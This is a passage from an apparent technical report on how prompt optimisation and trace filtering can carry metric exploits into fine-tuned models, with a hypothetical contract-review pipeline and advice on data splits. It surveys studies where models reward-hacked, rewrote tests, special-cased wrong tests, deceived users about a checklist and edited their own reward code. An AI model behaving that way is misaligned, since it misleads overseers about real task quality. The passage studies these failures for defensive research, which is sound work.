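Reinforcement learning improved on the optimised prompt in all six pairings, while supervised fine-tuning did so in only three of nine. Keeping the prompt in place may have helped, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and prompt optimisers. Ziems and colleagues also trained for much longer, using 750 steps of four inputs with 12 runs on each input, or 36,000 runs in total.

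Adding a prompt search to reinforcement learning lowered the score by 2.2 points in one pairing, Qwen3 8B on private requests. Scores varied by more than that between runs, so the drop may be due to chance. The gains on this task also need more caution than those on other tasks, because the same kind of judge scored both the training runs and the final tests. Some of the improvement could have come from learning what the judge rewards.

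### How a search changes the exploit share

The exploit share is the fraction of the kept traces that passed through a metric exploit. If *S* sound traces and *E* exploit traces pass the filter, it is

$$\frac{E}{S+E}$$

Suppose the engineers run the contract reviewer on 1,000 clauses with each prompt, and lawyers then sort the passing explanations by hand.

| | Seed prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
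| Sound explanations that pass | 500 | 520 |
| Exploits that pass | 20 | 230 |
| Pass rate | 52% | 75% |
| Exploit share | 3.8% | 30.7% |

The prompt search raised the pass rate by 23 points and produced 230 more training examples, but 210 of those are exploits. The number of sound explanations rose by 4%, while the number of exploits rose more than tenfold. Without the lawyers' work, the engineers would know only about the higher pass rate and the extra examples.

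The new exploits could also be concentrated in the clauses where they do the most damage. If every clause that passed with the seed prompt still passes in the same way, the 230 additional traces all come from the 480 clauses that the seed prompt failed. Those are probably the hardest clauses, and a main reason for running the prompt search first is to get more training data on them. About 91% of that data would be exploits.

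A stricter threshold might make the problem worse. Exploits pass because they raise the judge's score, so they may score higher than sound explanations. If a higher threshold kept half of the sound explanations and 90% of the exploits, it would leave 260 sound explanations and 207 exploits, raising the exploit share to 44%.

The figure also depends on what the engineers count. Each of the reviewer's traces becomes two training examples, one for each module. If the exploit affects only the written explanation, it appears in 230 of the 1,500 examples, or 15%, but in 31% of the examples that teach the model to write explanations.

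An exploit can also spread to traces that would have passed without it. In Wahi's contract incident, the optimised prompt added a preamble to every explanation. If the explanations that passed before optimisation would still have passed without the preamble, the reported pass rates imply that very roughly 70% of the passing traces passed only because of it. But if engineers had fine-tuned a model on the passing traces, every training example would have contained the preamble.

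### When the optimised prompt belongs to a judge

Prompt optimisation can also affect training data through the labels. Suppose the company wants a small, cheap model that sorts clauses into acceptable and unacceptable. Lawyers label 300 clauses, and an optimiser searches for a judge prompt, this time using agreement with the lawyers' labels as the metric. The judge then labels 100,000 more clauses, and the engineers train the small model on those labels.

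Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating language-model applications, can already do the first part by running MIPROv2 on a judge's prompts, using examples with known scores. Wahi's work on code quality used a judge's scores instead of people's, but not to train a model.

This arrangement lacks the usual kind of trace filter, because the lawyers' labels cover only the 300 clauses and nothing checks the judge's verdicts on the rest. The unfiltered run in DSPy's tutorial on bank queries had no such check either, and the small model ended up about as accurate as the model that labelled its training data.

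The pattern of the judge's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose the judge agrees with the lawyers on 90% of the labels. If the errors are scattered at random, most of the labels for every kind of clause will still be correct, and the small model may learn the right rule despite the errors. But if the judge is wrong about every clause that limits liability, and those clauses make up 10% of the data, the small model will learn to get them wrong too.

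A judge that has learned very little can also score well on agreement. If the lawyers accept 90% of clauses, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Similarly, the winning judge prompt in Wahi's parser incident gave every piece of code a 3, and a model trained on those labels would have learned to do the same.

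## Whether an exploit found by a prompt persists in the weights

In the worked example of the contract reviewer, exploits made up 30.7% of the traces that passed the filter. How much harm they do depends on what the fine-tuned model learns from them. Lawyers will probably use that model with a short prompt that doesn't ask for statutes or stock phrases, and it may or may not supply them anyway. The argument that it will has four premises:

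1. The optimised prompt makes exploits more common in the system's outputs.
2. The trace filter keeps those exploits, because it uses the same metric that they exploit.
3. Fine-tuning on the kept traces with the prompt removed turns the behaviour into a default, which the model shows without any instruction.
4. The default carries over to new inputs.

Researchers have tested each premise, but mostly with human-written prompts. No known study tracks an exploit found by an automated optimiser through filtering and into a fine-tuned model.

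### More exploits from the optimised prompt

The preamble in Wahi's contract incident is the clearest example from real work. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, by Biddulph and colleagues, provides more controlled evidence from running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and following the hint earned a higher reward. In the second, the model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work, and the judge tended to give lower scores when the model admitted flaws. In the third, simulated users asked about false ideas, and the model earned a higher reward for agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice before. One of GEPA's prompts for this third task included instructions to check each user's history, debunk the idea for sceptics and confirm it for believers.

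Reinforcement learning still earned more reward than any GEPA prompt on two of the three tasks, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. But it doesn't always find more exploits. In tests by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations. On two sets of rules with planted loopholes, however, it found 52% in each, while the evolutionary search EvoPrompt found 52% in one and 59% in the other.

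*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that prompts affected exploitation less than the researchers expected. It tested five models on three puzzle games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the models could read a hidden solution or exploit a bug. Some prompts forbade cheating, and others added pressure, up to a warning that the model's existence depended on winning. The result is a good reason to doubt that vague pressure in an optimised prompt does much harm. It is less relevant to a prompt that spells out the exploit, as the preamble in Wahi's incident did.

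The premise can also fail because the model already exploits the metric. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before optimisation began. A prompt search adds little in such a case, but the exploit can still reach the training data.

### What passes the filter

A filter that relies on a flawed metric will keep some exploits even if nobody encourages them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how many exploits such a filter keeps, using a task where they could calculate the true quality exactly. The model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and the test is in another. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept any answer.

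The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 traces with an ordinary prompt and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

This premise may not hold, because engineers can use a different filter. Bhat and colleagues, for instance, required each trace to match a fixed label as well as satisfy a judge, and many exploits would fail such a check. An exploit may also raise scores too little to change which traces pass. Suppose that citing a statute adds 0.05 to the judge's score and the threshold is 0.66. The citation then changes the result only for explanations that would otherwise have scored between 0.61 and 0.66. But if the optimised prompt requires citations, nearly every kept trace will contain one anyway, as with Wahi's preamble.

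### A small share that reinforcement learning amplifies

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on the 15,599 traces, and the models hacked (the researchers' word for exploiting the metric) almost none of the time. This is weak evidence against persistence, because even a model that imitated its training data perfectly would hack in only about 1.2% of cases. With an exploit share of 30.7%, such a model would hack in nearly a third of its outputs.

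The fine-tuning had also changed the weights in a way that the first test didn't reveal. When the researchers continued with reinforcement learning, using the same flawed test as the reward, the hacking rate rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It reached 96% in a final evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B. Neither model had learned to hack from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout.

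The way the models cheated is further evidence. Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by rewriting the test, which was one of the tricks in o4-mini's traces. A smaller model that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number instead.

Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack, and some smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time. To test whether these models had seen too few examples of hacking, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. During reinforcement learning, hacking began later with the 5% sets. One model's hacking rate eventually reached about 80% regardless of the share, while another's levelled off at 19% with the 5% set and at roughly half with the larger shares.

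In these experiments, a few bad traces had a lasting effect, but it became large only after reinforcement learning. The task prompt stayed the same throughout, so the experiments don't show what happens when engineers remove the prompt that produced the traces.

### Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested prompt removal with a filter that let no exploits through. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave the answer for 10, 20 and 0 as 20. To pass that test, the model had to special-case it, for example by adding code that returns 20 for exactly those numbers. The experiment had four steps:

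1. The researchers gave the model a system prompt with an instruction to pass the tests, even if this meant special-casing wrong ones, and a warning that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks, according to a judge model.
2. They generated ten solutions for each problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks. They also checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
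3. They removed the instruction to pass the tests and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems and solutions, including the reasoning before each solution.
4. They tested the model on new problems from the same distribution.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. A second copy, trained with the instruction to hack left in place, hacked less than before. Training on honest examples with the instruction removed led to nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the instruction left in. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because a model trained on hacks with the instruction present partly learns to follow the instruction.

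Imitating the final answers alone would have produced no hacks, so the researchers examined the reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted in 20% that one of them was wrong. In the trace for the smallest-number problem, it considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote a correct solution. Training on such a trace rewards the honest answer, but it also teaches the model to think about getting around tests, which could lead to a hack on another problem.

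Other work makes this explanation plausible. Anthropic fine-tuned models on documents about reward hacking and found that their hacking rates changed, mostly within the first 64 training steps. But those steps covered about 59 million tokens, far more than 146 solutions contain.

Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. This generally works only when the two models share starting weights, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But for every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. The researchers concluded that the effect wasn't purely subliminal, though subliminal learning may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the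 effect was strongest.

The falls in hacking in the GPT-4.1 models suggest that training on honest answers reduces hacking, while training on reasoning about the tests increases it. A model that already reasons about the tests a lot has little more to learn from that reasoning, so the honest answers probably have the larger effect.

A simple experiment, training GPT-4o-mini on the solutions without the reasoning, would help to separate these explanations. If hacking no longer rose, the reasoning would be the likely cause, but if it still rose, the code itself would have to pass on the trait. The researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test but did not report one.

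The filter could also have distorted the set of problems. If it removed the problems where hacking came most naturally, the remaining traces would mostly show the model discussing hacks on problems where hacking was awkward. Generating ten solutions for each problem reduces this risk. Even if the model hacked a problem 80% of the time, ten independent attempts would include at least one honest solution 89% of the time.

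For the contract reviewer, the finding means that a passing trace could do harm even if its final explanation is sound. The reviewer might note in its reasoning that the judge likes statutes before deciding that none applies. But the experiment used only one kind of programming problem, plus a multiple-choice version of it, and its prompt encouraged cheating more openly than many optimised prompts would. The researchers also said that this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models hack.

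### Recontextualisation

If removing a hack-encouraging prompt before training can make a model hack more, replacing a discouraging prompt with a permissive one might make it hack less. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, generated outputs with a prompt that discouraged a behaviour, then trained the model as if it had received a more permissive one. This teaches the model to repeat its good behaviour even when the prompt allows otherwise, and to associate any misbehaviour with permission.

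One of their experiments closely resembles the filtering and fine-tuning steps of the contract reviewer's pipeline. Users asked for a piece of work and said they would grade it on a crude measure, such as its length or the presence of certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each request, a judge scored them on that measure alone, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best ones. When they used the same prompt for generation and training, the model gamed the measures more after training, whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming, or discouraged it. When the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt, the model gamed the measures less than it had before training. A training prompt that generally invited the model to overfit the grading criteria reduced gaming more than one that described the particular trick.

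The increase with a neutral prompt is direct evidence that selecting outputs with a bad metric and training on them can be enough to strengthen an exploit. An optimised prompt could make the problem worse by supplying more exploits to select from.

Recontextualisation also reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and special-casing on programming problems where the first of three tests was always wrong. The 2026 conference version adds a task where the model could overwrite the function that evaluated its code, and recontextualisation reduced that behaviour too.

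Recontextualisation has drawbacks. In the sycophancy experiment, the model scored 57.6 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, after ordinary training and about 55.5 after recontextualisation. On AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of responses, it scored 31.8 after ordinary training and between 29.3 and 31.9 after different versions of recontextualisation. In another experiment, the researchers used a lie detector to help set the reward. Recontextualisation reduced deception when the detector was weak and caught 70% of lies. With a detector that caught 95%, the model deceived users in 6.0% of cases after recontextualisation and 4.4% after ordinary training. Each figure has a standard error of nearly one point, so the difference could be chance, but the method showed no benefit when the metric was already good.

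These results suggest that removing the optimised prompt from the training examples can help or harm, depending on what the prompt asks for. If GEPA adds an instruction to cite a statute in every explanation, removing it teaches the model to cite statutes unprompted. Removing an instruction to cite only statutes that apply should instead teach the model to be careful unprompted.

### Inoculation prompting

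Engineers can also change the training prompts without changing the outputs. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed examples after adding an explicit request for the flaw. In one experiment, every training example was a program that passed a visible test by returning a fixed value. The researchers trained Qwen2 7B with added instructions, such as a request for code that works only on the given test, then tested it without them. It hacked less than a copy trained without the instructions. With two of the four instructions, it also did better than before training, probably because it still learned from the bad programs to follow requests and write valid Python.

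Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use C#, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts can't by itself explain the result. The inoculation instruction seems to work because it gives the model a reason for the behaviour, so training doesn't need to change what the model does by default. Wichers and colleagues also report that Tan and colleagues, in a parallel study, found that inoculation reduces subliminal learning.

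An optimised prompt that openly describes an exploit could accidentally protect the model if it stays in the training examples. Removing the prompt removes that protection. DSPy's current fine-tuning tool seems to keep the instructions, so it may carry less of this risk than the 2024 recipe, which replaced them with a plain prompt.

The protection from inoculation can be fragile. In a test on sycophancy, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. Early experiments also suggested that inoculation may weaken with longer training. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they examined more willing to misbehave on request.

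Later studies disagree about how well describing a bad behaviour in the training prompt keeps models from showing it without that prompt. In *Countdown-Code*, models hacked nearly 100% of the time during reinforcement learning with a description of the loophole in the prompt, and almost never once the researchers removed it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code with a prompt describing a malicious assistant still gave misaligned answers under some other system prompts, including a harmless one.

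Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found only partial protection in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted any solution if the model's own test function ran without an error, so an empty test earned full reward. They compared ordinary training, inoculation and their own method, which penalises the model for changing how it responds when it has no system prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that hacked the grader.

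| System prompt at test time | Ordinary training | Inoculation | Penalty for changing the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 49.8 | 42.7 | 0.2 |
| None | 41.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Explicit ban on hacking | 53.6 | 39.1 | 0.0 |

In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects which outputs the model produces during training. An instruction to hack leads to more hacks for the model to learn from, which may offset some of the instruction's benefit. This problem doesn't arise when the traces already exist, as in BootstrapFinetune. The penalty worked much better here and kept most of the accuracy gain, but the researchers tested it against hacking on only one task.

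### How far a learned exploit spreads

An exploit in the contract reviewer could spread to other prompts as well as other clauses. Zhao and colleagues studied the spread to other prompts by fine-tuning 120 models on four behaviours, using one of 15 system prompts for each model. After Qwen3-4B learned to hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it hacked 69.0% of the time with that prompt and 69.5% of the time with others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 87.9% and 87.1%.

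Behaviour that a model learned under more unusual prompts, such as descriptions of a distinctive character, often spread less to other prompts. The researchers measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal state compared with having no system prompt. The bigger the change, the less the behaviour spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Prompt removal replaces a long, specific prompt with a plain one, so it probably lets a learned exploit spread most widely.

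Keeping the optimised prompt in place during fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the exploit will appear only under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. The sycophancy spread further than it did without the goblin training, and the gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and other prompts was 7.4 points instead of 20.7.

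Several studies have found that exploits also spread to new tasks. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called School of Reward Hacks, with examples of a model gaming simple measures on harmless requests. Models trained on it also gamed new measures, and some showed unrelated misaligned behaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after GPT-4.1 was trained to hack tasks where the harm was minor, its rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the behaviour carry over.

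In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov tested their models in coding environments structured differently from the training ones, and the reward hacking still carried over. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning would have the same result.

*Countdown-Code* separates the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% at the start to 41% after both stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to rewrite tests in the number game, but on HumanEval they copied the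 expected answers into their code. They seem to have learned a general tendency to take shortcuts as well as the specific trick of rewriting tests.

Some exploits work only in certain environments. In another of Wahi's incidents, an agent listed the files in its directory, found saved results from earlier evaluations, and copied the expected answer for the current case. A model trained on those traces might look for such files in the lawyers' system and find none. Citing an irrelevant statute doesn't depend on anything in the environment, so the contract reviewer could do it with any clause.

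### Surface habits and skill

A habit that pleases the judge might also be easier to learn than the skill the engineers want. A statute citation can take nearly the same form in hundreds of traces, while every faulty clause needs its own analysis. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly, so the model is more likely to learn a pattern from a small dataset if it recurs in many examples.

Wichers and colleagues' work on restaurant reviews provides some support for this. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of reviews, using a dataset where reviews with the tag "ambiance" always had a rating of 3 or 4 on a scale of 0 to 4, and the others always had a lower one. The model could therefore use the tag to tell whether a rating was high, but not to pick the exact rating. The researchers then tested it on new reviews with the pattern reversed. Its accuracy was well below that of a model whose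 training data had no such pattern, so it had relied at least partly on the tag.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. It warned that later training can spread a habit like this, "especially if those outputs are reused in supervised fine-tuning", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

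The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Mentions were therefore about 80 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that surface habits don't always spread more easily than other behaviours. After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, it mentioned them in 56.0% of responses with that prompt and 39.4% with others, while hacking spread completely. Useful skills can also persist without the prompt, as Ye and colleagues' distillation experiments showed with medical questions. None of these studies taught a model a surface habit and a skill from the same traces and compared how quickly it learned each, so it remains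 a reasonable suspicion that the model learns the habit first.

### The nearest study to the full chain

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing all four premises together. The model attempted a task, received its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again with all of this in its context. The study didn't use a prompt optimiser, but this loop resembles GEPA's reflection step, except that the advice applies to one task and the software never turns it into a reusable prompt.

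In one task, the model had to report whether a user had completed a checklist before an expensive experiment. Some items were unfinished, and the model could earn a high reward only by deceiving the user. GPT-4o-mini never did this in about 10,000 single attempts. With repeated reflection, it deceived the user in 2% of runs, and the most susceptible model did so in 97%. A search guided by feedback can therefore find exploits that a model almost never produces by itself.

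The researchers then used reflection to produce training data. They worked through four tasks in order, from agreeing with a user's philosophical views to falsifying the checklist. GPT-4o-mini had up to five attempts at each task, and the researchers added the attempt that passed the reward threshold to the training set. They fine-tuned the model on these attempts before moving on to the next task. They also tested it, without reflection, on tasks it hadn't trained on. For comparison, they repeated the process with single attempts and the same budget of generated text.

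In the final test, the model had access to a mock copy of the code that calculated its reward. In two of the three runs with reflection, the fine-tuned model rewrote that code to give itself a higher reward, though very rarely. It never did so in the single-attempt runs.

This suggests that exploits found through feedback can influence a model after the feedback is removed. But the tasks left no honest way to earn a high reward, so every passing attempt was an exploit, whereas the contract reviewer's data would contain many sound explanations. The reflection runs were also small, with 12 to 144 training examples for each later task they completed. Two of the three reflection runs finished all four training tasks, but only one of the single-attempt runs did, because the others produced too few passing examples to continue. The difference in the final test could therefore come from the amount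 of training as well as from how the models found their exploits.

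## Data splits when one dataset serves several stages

Labelled clauses are scarce because a lawyer has to write a note for each one, so engineers are tempted to reuse them throughout the chain. The same clause can be used to propose prompts, choose the winning prompt, produce a training trace, choose a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), and run the final test. Some of this reuse does little harm, but some of it makes later measurements unreliable. Statisticians have studied how reuse affects choosing and testing models, but much less is known about how it affects training data that a model writes for itself.

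### The path of an example through BetterTogether

In the BetterTogether experiments, Soylu and colleagues had 1,000 training examples and a separate test set for both the Wikipedia questions and the school maths problems.

| Stage | Examples used | What they affect |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing prompts | 100 of the 1,000 | The demonstrations in each candidate prompt |
| Choosing the winner | 250 others from the 1,000 | Which of six candidates goes forward |
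| Generating traces | All 1,000 | The fine-tuning data |
| Choosing a checkpoint | None, because training always ran for five passes | Nothing |
| Second prompt search | A new 100 and 250 from the reshuffled 1,000 | The final prompt |
| Final test | 1,500 Wikipedia questions or 1,319 maths problems | The reported accuracy |

The sets of 100 and 250 questions didn't overlap, so no question could serve as a demonstration in a prompt and also count towards that prompt's score. But the winning prompt then ran on all 1,000 questions, including the 350 used in the search. On the iris task, the search used all 50 training flowers, split into 15 and 35, so every trace came from a flower already used in the search.

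### What the reuse spoils

The winning prompt's average score on its 250 selection examples is already too high because of selection noise, and fine-tuning on some of those examples adds another bias. Llama 3 8B answered about 47% of the Wikipedia test questions correctly with an optimised prompt. If it did equally well on the training questions, about 117 of the 250 selection questions ended up in the fine-tuning data with correct answers, and the model trained on each of them five times. Comparing the tuned model with the original on those 250 questions would therefore credit the tuned model for questions it had trained on.

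BetterTogether's second prompt search has this weakness, because it chooses among prompts for the tuned model using questions from the same 1,000. Practised answers would distort the choice if they raised some candidates' scores more than others. Prompts without demonstrations look more like the plain prompt in the training examples, so they could bring back practised answers more easily and win for that reason. Soylu and colleagues didn't measure this effect. Despite the reuse, the second search raised test accuracy on the Wikipedia questions for all three models.

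No test question influenced a prompt, a trace or a weight, so each strategy's test accuracy is still a fair estimate. But picking the best strategy by its test score turns the test set into a selection set. Soylu and colleagues compared eight strategies this way, and some of the winning margins were tiny. Combining the two methods beat the best alternative by 0.6 points for Mistral 7B on the maths problems and by 1.3 points for Llama 2 on the iris task, which is less than one flower out of 50.

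This probably did little harm to the training data in this case. Each module's prompt held at most three demonstrations, so across the three modules of the Wikipedia program, at most nine of the 1,000 questions could have been run with a prompt that already contained their worked answers. A prompt like the one in Lumer and colleagues' study, where an answer key made up nearly half of the words, would give the model many more answers to copy.

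### Overfitting the choice of a model

Tuning too much on one dataset was a problem before language models. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) adjusted a simple classifier's few settings step by step to lower the error on held-out parts of a small dataset, and repeated this with 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each. On average, this held-out error kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

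Giving the classifier more settings to tune often made it less accurate on test data. One version had a separate setting for every input feature. On the "heart" benchmark, its selection error was 13% lower than the simpler version's, but it got 22.8% of the test cases wrong, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version.

Cawley and Talbot also examined a common shortcut in cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, or folds, and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. The shortcut is to tune the settings once on all the data and then keep them fixed during cross-validation. This understated the error rate on all 13 benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, even with only two settings to tune. The remedy is to repeat the tuning in each round, using only the training folds.

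Repeating the tuning in each fold gives a nearly unbiased estimate of how well the whole procedure works, as long as the examples are independent draws from the cases the system will handle. The contract reviewer's engineers could roughly satisfy that condition by keeping all of a supplier's contracts in the same fold. The extra computation is harder to accept, since ten folds require ten prompt searches. The size of the bias may also differ for prompts, because a prompt search tries far fewer candidates than a numerical optimiser, but a single prompt can contain whole answers.

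### The reusable holdout

How often analysts can reuse a holdout, a set kept aside for checking results, depends on whether earlier results influence what they test next. DSPy's random search creates its candidates without using their selection scores, so the usual calculation for the best of several prompts applies. GEPA does what statisticians call adaptive reuse. It develops new prompts from those that did well on the selection set, so its later candidates already reflect that set's peculiarities.

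Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used pure noise to demonstrate the danger of reusing a holdout set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst found the features that matched the labels in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 that matched best in the training set. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets.

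Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts software between the analyst and the holdout. If the analyst were testing prompts, it would work like this:

1. Calculate the prompt's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, report only the training average.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
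4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose prompts don't overfit learns almost nothing about the holdout, so it stays almost as reliable as an unused one. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every reported score is close to the true average until the budget runs out. The number of scores can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few prompts overfit.

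The proof's guarantee requires far more data than most prompt engineers have. For 16 prompts, an error of at most ten points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula requires about 1.1 million holdout examples. The researchers say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. They used much looser values in their experiment, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting.

GEPA also breaks Thresholdout's assumption that the analyst has no other access to the holdout, because GEPA uses each prompt's score on each selection example to decide which prompt to develop next. Engineers could still apply Thresholdout to a separate set that GEPA does not use.

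A simpler result from the same paper is more useful at this scale. If engineers learn only *k* yes-or-no answers from a test set, their work can follow at most 2^*k* different paths. The chance that the next result is misleading is then at most 2^*k* times what it would be on fresh data. If that chance is 1% on fresh data, it is at most 8% after three answers. Engineers who check only whether the new version is better therefore use up a test set much more slowly than engineers who study every score.

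### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions face the same problem, because entrants submit many times and adjust their work to the public scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats that previous best, so entrants can't learn from small fluctuations.

One test of the Ladder was an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard scored the combined guess well above chance, although that guess did no better than chance on other labels. The Ladder's score stayed close to the guess's true accuracy. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking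 as the original leaderboard.

Blum and Hardt's guarantee covers only the best score so far. With *n* examples and *k* submissions, the error is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

however the entrants choose their submissions. For 16 prompts and 250 selection clauses, the full version of this bound still allows an error of nearly 50 points, so it offers the contract reviewer's engineers no real assurance.

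The rule is still a good habit. In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far, measured on the same examples. If two prompts get different results on 20% of 250 clauses, that margin is about 2.8 points, or seven clauses. Blum and Hardt call this a heuristic, not a proper significance test. They also suggest that people sometimes reuse a holdout without much harm because they unknowingly follow the Ladder, checking only whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their best one so far.

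The chain makes this habit harder to keep, because several stages may each keep their own best score on the same set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses the similar case of one entrant with several accounts. The number of examples its analysis requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If the prompt search, threshold choice and checkpoint choice all use one selection set, engineers should treat them as three accounts.

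### A split for 1,000 labelled clauses

Because theory offers so little protection, separate sets are the safest choice. If the company has 1,000 labelled clauses, including those for the final test, the following division would be reasonable. The standard errors, in percentage points, assume that pass rates are near 50% and that the two systems in a comparison get different results on 20% of the clauses.

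| Set | Clauses | Use | Standard error of a pass rate | Standard error of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search set | 100 | Propose prompts | – | – |
| Selection set | 250 | Choose the prompt | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Trace set | 350 | Generate training data | – | – |
| Checkpoint set | 100 | Choose among saved versions of the model | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Final test set | 200 | Compare the finished system with the original, once | 3.5 | 3.2 |

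The final test would measure the gain with a margin of error of about six points, enough to confirm a large improvement but not a small one. The test would need about 850 clauses for the 95% confidence interval around an observed three-point gain to exclude zero. Engineers who fix the number of training passes in advance, as Soylu and colleagues did, don't need a checkpoint set. They could move its 100 clauses to the final test and reduce the margin of error to about five points.

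The standard errors also assume that the clauses are independent. Contracts from one supplier often share a template, so a random split would put nearly identical clauses in different sets. Lumer and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping their questions by source article and assigning whole groups to the test set first, then to the selection set, then to the search set. The lawyers' clauses could be grouped by supplier. Grouping prevents leaks between sets, but related clauses still carry less information than independent ones. If each contract supplies five clauses and their results correlate at 0.2, then 200 test clauses give about as much information as 111 independent ones.

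This design reduces the amount of training data. If 60% of the traces pass the filter, the 350 trace clauses yield 210 training examples. Reusing the search and selection clauses as well would bring the total to 420. Engineers can avoid this loss if their judge can score an explanation without a lawyer's note, because they can then generate traces from unlabelled clauses.

### Cross-fitting the traces

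Cross-fitting gets the lost traces back without letting any clause meet a prompt that it helped to create. It applies Cawley and Talbot's remedy to the production of training data. The engineers keep the checkpoint and final test sets aside and use the other 700 clauses as follows:

1. Divide the 700 clauses into halves A and B, keeping each supplier's contracts together.
2. Run a prompt search on half A, with 100 clauses for proposing prompts and 250 for choosing the winner.
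3. Use the winning prompt to generate traces from the 350 clauses in half B, and filter them.
4. Run a new search on half B and use its winner to generate traces from half A.
5. Combine the traces, replace both optimised prompts with the same plain prompt, and fine-tune.

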